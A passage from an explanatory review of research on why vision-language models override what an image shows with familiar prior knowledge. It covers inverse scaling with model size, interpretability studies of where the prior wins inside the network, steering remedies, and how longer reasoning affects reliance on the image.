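The researchers compared every pair of models from the same family on each category with at least 20 questions, which gave 10,434 comparisons. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the questions that only the smaller model got right outnumbered those that only the larger one got right by at least five. They found 375 such cases (3.6%), involving 4,342 different questions that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one did not.

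Smaller models had their biggest lead on Jigsaw, a set of 150 puzzles that ask which piece completes a picture. Qwen3-VL's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84%, compared with 60% for the version with 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The smaller model solved 45 puzzles that the larger one missed, and the larger one solved 9 that the smaller one missed. Those counts were 44 and 11 when the 4-billion-parameter model was compared with the dense 32-billion-parameter one. In Molmo 2, they were 43 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

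These losses of accuracy are real, but over-correction is only one possible cause of the declines in the study. It is an unlikely cause for Jigsaw, because nothing about a puzzle piece suggests a familiar wrong answer.

In some other cases, the smaller model did poorly too. One category asks which of four images is a real photograph. When the researchers repeated this test, InternVL3.5's 2-billion-parameter model scored 23.5%, about what guessing would give, while the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 2.3%. Another category offers two answers about how the camera moved between pictures. Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9%, also near chance, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 24.1%. A score so far below 50% suggests that the larger model may be detecting the movement but reporting its direction backwards.

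#### How strong is the evidence?

With more than 10,000 comparisons, some smaller models will come out ahead by chance. Without correction, 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant at the 5% level. Saxena and colleagues applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives. This left 54 significant cases when they corrected for only the 375 selected comparisons, and 16 when they corrected for all 10,434. The second figure is fairer because they chose the 375 cases by looking at the results. In 5,000 comparisons, larger models led by at least five questions, and 2,478 of those leads were significant under the same correction.

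The threshold of five questions is also low compared with the noise in the test. Rerunning six of the strongest cases on different hardware, with the same prompts, changed the lead by up to 11 questions, and more than two thirds of the 375 cases had a lead of 10 or less. Reversing the order of the answers cut the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's lead over the 32-billion-parameter one on Jigsaw from 30 questions to 9. The smaller model stayed ahead in all 17 reruns, so the strongest cases look real, though the exact size of their leads is uncertain.

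Mixture-of-experts models account for only part of the pattern. Restricting the analysis to dense models left 193 cases, and eight categories still showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families. But in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, the smallest model answered at least five more questions correctly than the largest in only 9 of 666 comparisons. In most categories with a decline, accuracy went up and down as model size increased rather than falling steadily.

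#### Does step-by-step prompting remove the declines?

The researchers reran both models in all 375 cases with a prompt to think step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, and the larger model now led by at least five in 101. The larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost.

This doesn't mean that reasoning fixed most of the problem, because part of the change came from the smaller models becoming less accurate in 251 of the cases. The researchers also selected cases in which the smaller model had an unusually large lead, so the average lead would probably have shrunk on any rerun.

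The effect also varied by benchmark. The smaller model kept its lead in only 7.6% of cases on the test portion of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, compared with 42.1% on BLINK, which includes Jigsaw, and 48.6% on MME, which includes identifying landmarks and celebrities. The prompt may help larger models more with reasoning than with visual perception, though the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

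#### What kind of errors are these?

Saxena and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check a sample of 1,300 questions that the larger model got wrong. It classified 97.4% as genuine errors rather than faulty questions or formatting problems. Three of the researchers checked 127 of them and judged by majority that 84.3% were genuine. But genuine errors include misreading the picture, bad reasoning, false knowledge and choosing a plausible wrong option, so these percentages can't be used to tell how many errors came from a prior.

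On a benchmark of altered pictures, a general loss of counting accuracy could easily look like over-correction. In Alibaba's own results for Qwen3-VL, accuracy on CountBench, a counting test, falls from 88.4% at 2 billion parameters to 84.9% at 4 billion and 80.5% at 8 billion. If the larger models also did worse at counting legs on altered animals, some of the drop in leg-counting accuracy might come from this general loss. Counting plain shapes, which have no usual number, would be a better control than counting legs on ordinary animals.

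### What else changes with size

Even a test that controls for recognition and vision can't isolate the effect of parameter count if the models differ in other ways. Companies often change the vision encoder between sizes. In Qwen3-VL, the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models have an encoder with about 0.3 billion parameters, and the larger models have one with about 0.4 billion. Accuracy on reversed arrows jumped from 32% to 76% between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which is where the encoder changes. The new encoder may have contributed to that jump, although the language backbone also doubled in size.

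The change is much larger in InternVL3.5, where models up to 14 billion parameters use a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder and the 38-billion-parameter model uses a 5.5-billion-parameter one. The bigger encoder may have contributed to the fall in the family's prior adherence rate on ViSiP-Bench, but most of that fall had already happened by 14 billion parameters, before the encoder changed.

A better encoder doesn't guarantee a better answer, either. In 50 of the InternVL3.5 cases that Saxena and colleagues found, the larger model did worse than the smaller one despite having a much larger encoder. Comparisons within Gemma 3 and Molmo 2 are cleaner because all Gemma 3 sizes share the same frozen encoder and both Molmo 2 models use the same encoder design. These two families still produced 46 of the 375 cases.

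Larger models are also often trained on more data, which can strengthen familiar associations or include more examples of unusual things. They may also have been trained on more of the benchmark questions, which would raise their scores regardless of how they weigh a picture against a prior.

Models can also differ in post-training, the later stage that teaches them to follow instructions and give preferred kinds of answer. This could change how readily a model says "Unknown", chooses an unlikely option or accepts a user's description of a picture, even if its vision and knowledge stay the same. Saxena and colleagues list training data and post-training among the possible causes of their results but could not separate their effects using released models.

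Finally, ranking models by total parameters can make the one with fewer active parameters count as larger. This happened with the biggest Jigsaw gap, which was between two Qwen3-VL models. When the researchers kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice as many active parameters, 239 cases remained in 8,214 comparisons (2.9%). The rate was 6.1% among the pairs they removed.

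## What happens inside the model when knowledge overrides sight?

A vision-language model can over-correct even when the detail that contradicts its prior has reached the language backbone. Researchers found this by examining and changing the internal activity of open models, mostly using pictures of recoloured objects. They disagree about when the prior becomes the stronger influence, and only a few compared models of different sizes.

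A language backbone passes its input through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's activations, which are a list of numbers. Each layer also contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the activations at the last position in the prompt, so information about a blue banana has to reach that position from the image tokens.

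### Is the detail lost?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked for the pictured colour inside ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. For the seven smaller ones, they trained linear probes on the backbone's activations, much as Vo and colleagues did with a vision encoder. The probes could already identify the colour a tenth of the way through the backbone. Their AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.865 and 1. Their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to favour the pictured colour or the usual one.

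A second measure compared a model's activations for the blue banana with its activations for an ordinary yellow one. If the model fails because it hardly registers the blue, the two should be more alike when it fails than when it succeeds. Six of the ten models showed no significant difference between successes and failures, and in three of the other four, the activations for the two bananas differed more in the failures. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models fail at arbitration, which is choosing between what the picture shows and what they already know, rather than at perception.

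Their definition of failure weakens this conclusion. They counted a picture as a failure if the usual colour had a higher final score than the pictured one. By this measure, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 model failed on 212 of 493 pictures. But in a later test on 293 of the pictures, the same model was 83.6% accurate before any intervention, so it could probably report the colour correctly for many of the 212 pictures counted as failures.

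As with the VLMBias probe, the model may not be able to use information that a probe can decode. The backbone's later layers may never use the colour information in the probed activations. The results also don't show that the backbone encodes a fifth leg as clearly as it encodes colour.

### Reading the answer layer by layer

In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply the model's final scoring step to the activations at the last position after an intermediate layer. This gives the logits the model would assign to each possible next word if it stopped at that layer. Repeating this for every layer shows at which layer "blue" overtakes "yellow".

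Small choices, such as how many forms of a word to include, affect this method's results. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the highest logit among up to six forms of each colour word, such as "blue" and "Blue". The pictured colour ranked 170th on average among BLIP-2's possible next tokens with only one form, and about third with all six.

In the seven smaller models, the pictured colour took a stable lead on average between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. An early lead did not make a model more reliable. The pictured colour took the lead at similar depths in LLaVA-OneVision (60%) and InternVL2 (66%), but it finished ahead in 96% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2.

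Across the seven models, the share of pictures on which the pictured colour won correlated much more strongly with the gap between the two colours' logits at the final layer (rank correlation 0.847) than with the difference between the blue-banana and yellow-banana activations (0.198). The strong correlation is unsurprising because the gap and the winner come from the same two logits. The weak result for the activations is more informative, and it also held for individual pictures. How strongly a model's activations registered the altered colour predicted which colour would win barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.528.

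### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching can test whether the model's answer depends on the information that probes and the logit lens find, which neither of those methods can show. Researchers run the model on the blue banana and again on the yellow one, then copy some activations from the yellow run into the blue run. If the answer changes to "yellow", the copied activations influenced it.

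Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this with 100 pictures in each of nine models, at a layer chosen from the crossover results. Copying the activations at every position changed the answer from the pictured colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of cases. This is nearly inevitable because the remaining layers then receive the same input as they would for a yellow banana. Copying only the image tokens produced 51% to 84% of such changes, while copying only the text tokens produced at most 2% and copying only the last position at most 1%. At that layer, then, the colour information the models relied on was still mainly at the image tokens. The test doesn't show the prior overriding that information, because the copied activations came from a picture of a yellow banana.

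Vankadaru and DuTell traced the information further by replacing activations with those from a greyscale copy of the same picture, one band of layers at a time, at either the image tokens or the answer position. In all eleven of their models, the evidence began at the image tokens and moved to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers. This probably explains why swaps at the last position did so little in the study by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, that study swapped activations at layer 12 of 32, but Vankadaru and DuTell found that the evidence moved at around layer 19, about 58% of the way through.

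It also raises a question about the logit lens, which put the colour crossover in LLaVA-1.5 at 42%. "Blue" may lead at the answer position before most of the evidence from the picture arrives there, so an early lead may not reflect a decision based on the picture. The two studies used different images, which could explain some of the gap.

Vankadaru and DuTell then identified the 20 attention heads in each model that most directly favoured the picture's answer. They replaced these heads' output with its average, which removes information specific to the picture. In seven of the eight architectures, all but Gemma 3, this reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had followed the picture, more than removing random heads from the same layers did. The visual evidence took the same route when the picture agreed with the prior, so over-correction seems to happen on the ordinary pathway for reading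 images rather than through a special mechanism for conflicts.

### The heads that retrieve knowledge

Lietzow and colleagues studied how a model gives an object's usual colour when the user asks for it. For each recoloured object, they swapped activations at the last position between the run where the model was asked about the picture and the run where it was asked about the usual colour. They kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which left between 73 and 212 of 467.

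Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads had a marked effect, mostly in the second half of the network. When the researchers zeroed the output of the heads that promoted the switch, between 68% and 96% of the answers about the usual colour changed, compared with 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that following the picture is the default and that using stored knowledge requires additional processing by these heads.

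The earlier "routing" heads change which information moves forward. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, they shift attention from the image tokens to the text when the question is about strawberries in general. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but pass on different information. The later "writing" heads directly raise or lower the scores of the colour words. The researchers found most of the same promoting heads with pictures of other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand. Removing the heads identified with these pictures changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture, though each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

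The contrast between the two kinds of answer depends partly on how the researchers chose the heads. They had looked for heads that respond to a change in the question. When they instead looked for heads that respond to a change in the picture, removing those heads altered up to 41% of the answers about the picture. Answers about the picture therefore depend on particular heads too, at least in some models.

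These heads may cause over-correction by retrieving the usual colour when the question doesn't ask for it. The study can't test this because it excluded every picture on which a model over-corrected. A direct test would be to take a model that says a five-legged dog has four legs, remove the heads, and see whether its answer changes to "five".

### Clarity against the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that the two effects add in log-odds gives a rough exchange rate between them. Their formula is

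log-odds of the picture's answer = a log τ − bπ + c

where τ is the clarity of the picture, π is the prior's lead in logits when the model gets no picture (relative to the average item), and a, b and c are constants fitted to each model. An untouched picture has τ equal to 1, and a blur of σ pixels reduces it to 1/(1 + σ²). In LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. One extra logit of prior therefore has about the same effect as halving τ, which takes a blur of only one pixel. The rate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for b runs from 0.10 to 0.35.

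The researchers also changed the strength of the prior directly by adding words before the statement the model had to complete. The three LLaVA models' decisions shifted as the formula predicts, which is better evidence of cause than comparing different pictures.

Most of the picture's influence comes from the object that contradicts the model's prior knowledge, such as the eagle on the pirate's shoulder. Blurring only this object reduced the lead of the answer supported by the picture by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. Greying out an equally large area elsewhere changed that lead by no more than 0.13 logits. When the whole picture was badly blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of decisions that followed the picture by 10 to 35 percentage points in the nine models tested.

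Sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast did not reliably improve any of the nine models, and cropping the picture to the object made eight of them follow the picture less often. On VLMBias, however, cropping helped.

Like the open models, the closed models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon followed the picture less often when it was blurred or noisy. Outsiders can't examine the closed models' activations, so they can't check whether the rest of the account applies.

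### Does the prior or the picture come first?

The recoloured pictures in several of these studies come from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which applied the logit lens to three models with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers showed a recoloured object and asked what colour most such objects are, the usual colour led at first and the pictured colour overtook it in the middle to late layers. When they asked about "this" object, the models settled on the pictured colour by the middle layers.

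The leading colour switched partway through for 58% of the recoloured pictures in LLaVA-NeXT, but for only 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the reverse order in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*. They gave five models pictures with false written descriptions, such as a red car described as blue. When a model ended up following the text, the answer that matched the picture had usually led in the middle layers and lost its lead near the end. Around the layer where the prediction changed most sharply, it moved towards the text in 85% of these failures and towards the picture in 89% of the cases that ended correctly.

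*Bigger Is Not Better* makes a third claim, that models commit to the prior in the first layers, before visual information starts to take effect in the middle layers. Like Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, it reports that probes can find the visual information throughout the backbone, and that models fail at arbitrating between this information and the prior.

| Study | What competes with the picture | Reported order |
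|---|---|---|
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | Knowledge the question asks for | Usual answer first, then the picture's |
| Lietzow and colleagues | Knowledge the question asks for | Picture first, then knowledge from about halfway |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Knowledge the question doesn't ask for | Picture overtakes at 36% to 71% of depth |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | The expected ending of a statement | Picture's evidence reaches the answer at 53% to 74% |
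| Li and colleagues | False text in the prompt | Picture leads in the middle, then the text |
| *Bigger Is Not Better* | Language priors | Prior in the first layers, picture in the middle |

The difference in tasks explains part of the disagreement. A false description is new information the model has to process, whereas the usual colour of a strawberry is already stored in its parameters. The late reversal that Li and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about over-correction caused by stored knowledge.

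The results also depend on which answers the researchers selected. Golovanevsky and colleagues counted changes of lead across all the recoloured pictures, most of which ended with the pictured colour even though the question asked for the usual one. Lietzow and colleagues kept only those that ended with the usual colour. The two groups would therefore see different final shifts even if the models worked the same way. Selection also affects the failures that Li and colleagues examined, which by definition end with the text in front.

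The depth varies partly because the models differ. Qwen models were late in both studies that measured it, at 71% for Qwen2-VL in one and 73% for Qwen2.5-VL in the other. But the depth also depends on the method, since results for the same model, LLaVA-1.5, were 42% and 58%.

The claim about the first layers is the hardest to reconcile with the others. It could be compatible with Lietzow and colleagues' late heads if a model starts with a general bias towards familiar answers and retrieves specific knowledge later. Lietzow and colleagues intervened only at the last position and acknowledge that they may have underestimated earlier processing at the image tokens. If the claim about the first layers rests on the logit lens, it needs a causal test, because an early lead for "yellow" may have little influence on the final answer.

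### What changes with size

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models settle on the picture's answer earlier. Their measurements support this for colour in two of three model families. The table gives the average depth at which the picture's answer took the lead.

| Family | Colour, smaller to larger model | Object size, smaller to larger model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (8 and 26 billion) | 66% to 37% | 55% to 54% |
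| Qwen2-VL (7 and 72 billion) | 71% to 57% | 64%, larger model not reported |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (7 and 13 billion) | 42% to 52% | 53% to 45% |

The larger LLaVA-v1.5 model crossed over later for colour and earlier for object size. Crossover depth also predicted success poorly across the seven smaller models, so an earlier crossover is not a reliable sign of less over-correction.

They also report that the larger models respond two to five times as strongly to the altered colour, measured by the distance between the activations for the blue and yellow bananas. This holds for InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but in LLaVA-v1.5 the distance was slightly smaller in the larger model. These distances depend on the number of dimensions in each model's activations and on their scale, so they are a poor way to compare models of different sizes.

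In the study by Lietzow and colleagues, the larger models spread knowledge retrieval over more heads. Removing the single most important head changed 41% of the usual-colour answers in Qwen2.5-VL at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion. In PaliGemma, the figure fell from 59% at 3 billion to 18% at 10 billion. If the same heads contribute to over-correction, it may be harder to fix in larger models by changing one or two components, though the study tested no models above 10 billion parameters.

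The main gap is that most of this work examined model families or sizes in which over-correction did not rise. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that their larger models gave the pictured colour as often as the smaller ones, or more often. None of the five studies that publish results for each model examined the internal workings of the larger Pixtral or Qwen2.5-VL models, which gave the familiar answer more often than their smaller versions on VLMBias. *Bigger Is Not Better* links inverse scaling to an early commitment to the prior. To show that this commitment causes the trend, researchers would need to find that it grows stronger with size and that weakening it reduces over-correction more in larger models.

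### Can changing the activations correct the answer?

Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push it towards one kind of answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues calculated these numbers from the average difference in activations between questions about "this" object and questions about "most" such objects. Among questions the models had first answered incorrectly, steering changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual answer to the one shown in the picture. Steering back towards the usual answer worked about 53% of the time for colour and 42% for size.

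The added numbers represent the difference between two questions, so steering may mainly switch the model from one task to the other. A model that answers "yellow" when the user has already asked about this banana has a different problem, so the high success rate does not mean that steering can fix most over-correction.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead based their steering on the difference between altered and ordinary pictures, and tested it on 293 pictures they had not used to calculate it. At the best settings, it raised the accuracy of three models by 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points, correcting about 15% to 32% of each model's original mistakes and introducing at most three new ones. In InternVL2, steering worked best at layer 3 of 32 and hardly at all at the crossover. This somewhat supports the view in *Bigger Is Not Better* that a correction has to come early.

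That paper's remedy, VisArb, acts before the language backbone by placing a sparse autoencoder between the vision encoder and the connector. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. The aim is to give the backbone a clearer signal from its first layer. The abstract reports that VisArb substantially reduced the dominance of language priors without harming performance on ordinary visual questions, but gives no figures.

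Li and colleagues' remedy acts at the other end of the network. When an answer has high probability at an intermediate layer but loses most of it by the final layer, the method mixes the intermediate layer's scores into the final ones. Their weight is the answer's intermediate probability multiplied by the fraction of it lost. An answer that drops from 80% to 20% has lost three quarters of its probability, so the intermediate scores get a weight of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. This raised accuracy by up to 9.4 points on tests with conflicting text. It could backfire in a model that favors the familiar answer first, by restoring that answer.

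Vankadaru and DuTell tried to strengthen the 20 heads that carry the picture's evidence. Tripling how far each head's output departed from its average corrected 12% to 33% of the decisions that had followed the prior. But on a second set of pictures, this worked better than the same change to random heads in only five of nine models, and it made too many correct decisions wrong. They also tried a different kind of steering on three LLaVA models, using pairs of ordinary photographs with yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points when the picture contradicted the model's default answer and fell by 3 to 12 points when the two agreed, which left the models slightly less accurate overall.

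## Does longer reasoning make a model trust its prior over the image?

Longer reasoning can make a vision-language model less accurate, but usually not by making it rely more on its prior. On altered pictures with neutral questions, models that reason before answering give the familiar answer slightly less often. When reasoning lowers accuracy, the more common cause is that the model relies less on the picture and more on its own earlier text.

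Model size and reasoning length are different things, and larger models often write less. Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, in *When to Think and When to Look*. At every level of difficulty, the 4-billion-parameter models wrote the most and the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the least. Comparing models by size therefore can't show whether reasoning itself suppresses perception.

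The best test uses the same model and images and changes only how much the model reasons. Comparing a model's long traces with its short ones gives weaker evidence, because a model may write more about questions that are hard for it.

### Accuracy and bias by length on VLMBias

Vo and colleagues compared long and short reasoning traces from o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 on VLMBias. As the traces got longer, accuracy rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. Across all lengths, the models' average accuracy was between 18% and 20%.

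Accuracy and the bias rate can fall together because some wrong answers aren't the familiar one. For example, between a model's medium-length and longest traces, correct answers could fall from 40% to 25% and familiar wrong answers from 40% to 30%, while other mistakes rise from 20% to 45%. On VLMBias, very long reasoning therefore goes with more mistakes of other kinds, such as miscounts, rather than more over-correction.

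The falling bias rate doesn't prove that reasoning reduces bias, because the models set the length of their own reasoning. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36.1% of the questions, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in its prior knowledge. If a model skips reasoning when its prior is strongest, its shortest traces will have a high bias rate regardless of how reasoning affects bias. The mix of subjects may also change with length, for instance if models reason longer about chessboards than about animals. The groups with the longest traces also contain only one answer for o3 and 13 for o4-mini.

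Reasoning models had their clearest advantage on chess pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored 27%, 43% and 44%, while the two models that answered without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, each scored 9%. But on animals, all three reasoning models scored below 1% and GPT-4.1 scored almost 10%. Reasoning may have helped on chess because a model can go through the board's fixed squares one at a time in writing. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

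The researchers also let o4-mini use tools, for example to crop the picture or zoom in. With tools, accuracy kept rising as the model spent more time. But o4-mini used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by just 1.9 points.

### Turning reasoning on for altered pictures

Alzahrani and colleagues tested this more directly on CounterCount. They gave a small and a large model from each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 the same altered pictures and questions, with thinking off and then on.

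| Question format | Change in accuracy with thinking | Change in familiar wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Model supplies the number | +4.6 points | −4.1 points |

Reasoning therefore slightly reduced over-correction on these pictures, by about as much as the warning about altered images did across all 16 models in the study. The results come from a single run. With thinking on, the models also picked their words partly at random, whereas with thinking off they always picked the most probable word. That difference could explain some of such a small change.

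A model's answer can also vary from one trace to the next. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) sampled eight traces from three models for each picture in CDH-Bench, a set of pictures that contradict common sense. It then calculated the chance that several traces, drawn at random from the eight, would all end in the familiar answer. If six of the eight do, for example, the chance that two random traces both do is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 54%. The chance that every drawn trace ended in the familiar answer was 14 to 18 points lower with eight traces than with one, and the chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 points higher.

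The paper concludes that the models had access to the visual evidence but their priors suppressed it. The results show that a model can reason its way to different answers about the same picture. They are weaker evidence that the model saw the altered detail, because extra attempts can only raise the chance of at least one correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, eight random guesses include the right answer 99.6% of the time.

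### Which tasks gain and which lose?

Most studies of reasoning use ordinary pictures, where the effect of reasoning depends heavily on the task. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. The table shows how the ordinary models' average performance changed when they were prompted to reason step by step instead of answering directly.

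| Task | Average change |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1% |
| Several images at once | +4.9% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Logic | +1.9% |
| Hallucination tests | +1.1% |
| Reading text in images | +0.8% |
| Spatial reasoning | +0.6% |
| General tests | +0.5% |
| Algorithmic puzzles | +0.2% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Locating objects | −4.6% |
| Counting objects | −4.8% |

The averages for logic and algorithmic puzzles hide a difference by size, since larger models often gained from reasoning and smaller ones often lost.

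Training a model to reason does not always make it worse at counting. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a version trained to reason, did 8.5% better at counting than ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, although it did 8.3% worse on spatial reasoning. On average, it improved by 6.3%. Five open reasoning models did much less well, with average changes between −2.3% and +1.6% compared with the models they were built from. Jin and colleagues suggest that the developers trained these five models too narrowly on mathematics.

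Bi and colleagues found a more general benefit from reasoning on MMMU. It raised average accuracy at every model size, and the smallest models gained the most. They prompted the same InternVL3.5 models to reason or not, but for Qwen3-VL they compared Alibaba's separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions, which also differ in training. They collected ten answers to each question and set length limits high enough that most reasoning traces weren't cut off.

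The gains came mainly in subjects that need calculation, such as physics and engineering. In literature, history, art and music, short answers were often as good or better. Bi and colleagues say this is because these subjects rely more on recognition and recall, for which a long trace mostly adds noise. On one question, the 32-billion-parameter thinking model was wrong in all ten attempts, while the ordinary version answered correctly with a single token.

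Removing the reasoning altogether sometimes makes little difference. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, 2026) tested five open reasoning models on five benchmarks, most of them about where objects are. To suppress the reasoning, they filled the space for it with a short statement that the final answer should come next. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one. It changed by less than 2 points in 21 of them.

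### Why accuracy can fall late in a trace

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, isolated the effect of reasoning length by interrupting a model's trace at a comma, full stop or line break and prompting the model to answer at once. Each comparison used the same question and trace, so differences in difficulty could not explain the results.

They did this with three open reasoning models on four benchmarks. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off. On MMStar, which tests vision broadly, and HallusionBench, which includes hand-edited charts and illusions, accuracy then fell more than 2% from its peak. This cancelled most of the earlier gain, so full reasoning was only slightly more accurate than answering directly.

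The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the mistakes that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after full reasoning. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% to misperceiving the picture, 33.05% to faulty logic and the rest to false knowledge. Some of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the right answer when made to answer at one or more earlier points in its reasoning. The paper puts these at 32.35%, probably of all mistakes, because it also says that most perception errors were recoverable. The figure is generous either way, because with many stopping points, some of the right answers will be lucky.

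Tian and colleagues think the models gradually use the image less as they reason. In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention going to image tokens fell to almost nothing as the reasoning trace went on. Showing the image again at four points in the trace raised final accuracy by about 1.5%. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. Jin and colleagues similarly found that models wrote comments re-examining the image steadily less often over the course of a trace.

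A model that loses information from the image might answer from its prior, but it might also recall a number incorrectly or repeat an earlier mistake. The error categories don't separate these cases, because overriding a visible detail could also be counted as misperceiving it.

### Changing the picture in the middle of a trace

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models look at an image again when they write that they will. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures with different answers to the same question. In one pair, an angle in a geometry diagram changes from 60° to 50°. After a model reasoned about the first picture, the researchers added a sentence about checking the figure again for mistakes, worded as if the model had written it. They then replaced the picture with the second one and let the model continue. The model processed the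 new picture from scratch, so it had all the information it needed.

| Qwen3-VL model | Version | Correct without a swap | Correct after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% |
| 8 billion | Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | Instruct | 70.5% | 49.6% |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | Thinking | 81.1% | 26.6% |
| 32 billion | Instruct | 79.6% | 61.8% |
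| 32 billion | Thinking | 84.9% | 36.6% |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| 235 billion (22 billion active) | Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% |

The thinking versions were more accurate without a swap and much less accurate after one. The same was true of Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL. In Moonshot AI's Kimi-VL, the thinking version still scored higher after the swap, at 27.4% compared with 21.4%, but its accuracy had fallen by 42 points compared with 27. The paper defines the baseline as accuracy on the second picture, but its baseline figures match the accuracy it lists for the first. For the Qwen3-VL models, accuracy on the two pictures differs by at most 4.4 points, so this hardly affects the result.

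Shi and colleagues also report that larger models often do worse. For the thinking versions, the drop in score grows from 39 points at 8 billion parameters to 55 at 235 billion. Most of that increase comes from the larger models' higher starting scores, since the smallest and largest thinking models scored about the same after the swap.

The researchers also varied how much of the original trace they kept. On the MathVista benchmark, the largest thinking model scored 93.5% with none of the trace, 75.0% with a quarter, 53.5% with half and 29.5% with all of it. This result is stronger than the one from VLMBias because the researchers set the length themselves. But a longer portion also contains more false statements about the new picture and, near the end, a false conclusion, so the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

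After long reasoning, the models still had the visual information from the new picture, but they didn't use it enough without outside help. When a separate message from the user told the largest thinking model to check the image again, its accuracy recovered from 34.1% to 85.4%. Doubling the attention to image tokens raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter thinking model by 18.2 points.

*When to Think and When to Look* reports more benefit from these reminders. Short phrases that refer back to the image were more common in successful traces, and inserting them when a model seemed uncertain improved its results on MMMU. The two findings are compatible if a reminder helps while the model is still uncertain but rarely changes a conclusion the model has already written down.

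This test shows models relying on their own earlier text rather than the picture, which is different from relying on a prior. The false information about the angle came from a picture the model had just seen, not from its training. Relying on earlier text is also reasonable in ordinary use, where pictures don't change halfway through an answer.

### Early answers tend to stick

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked the probability that 18 models gave to each answer as their reasoning traces progressed on questions from mathematics, physics and general science tests. The models often settled on their final answer before the trace began or within its first few steps, and the rest of the trace mostly made them more confident. If a model's first guess comes from its prior, this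 tendency could preserve an over-correction.

Part of this pattern follows from the method. The researchers grouped traces by whether the final answer was right, so the probability of the right answer was bound to end up higher in the correct group. The early split is more informative because it shows that the first steps already predict the result.

To measure how often reasoning changes an answer for the better, they calculated

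net gain = share of wrong first answers corrected − share of right first answers overturned

The net gain from reasoning is the share of wrong answers it corrects minus the share of right answers it overturns. If it corrects 20 of 40 wrong answers and overturns 6 of 60 right ones, the net gain is 50% − 10%, or 40 percentage points. Models trained to reason had larger net gains than ordinary models prompted to reason. For the Qwen3-VL thinking models, the gain was largest when the text described most of the problem and shrank as more of the information moved from the text to the image. InternVL3.5's reasoning mode didn't show this decline, so training probably matters as well as the task.

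Zhao and colleagues tested how an early error affects a model's answer by opening the reasoning trace with a false statement about the image. Accuracy fell substantially in the open models. It recovered somewhat when the researchers added "But I think" after the statement, which gave the model a chance to contradict it. The closed models made similar mistakes but resisted misleading text better and sometimes corrected themselves.

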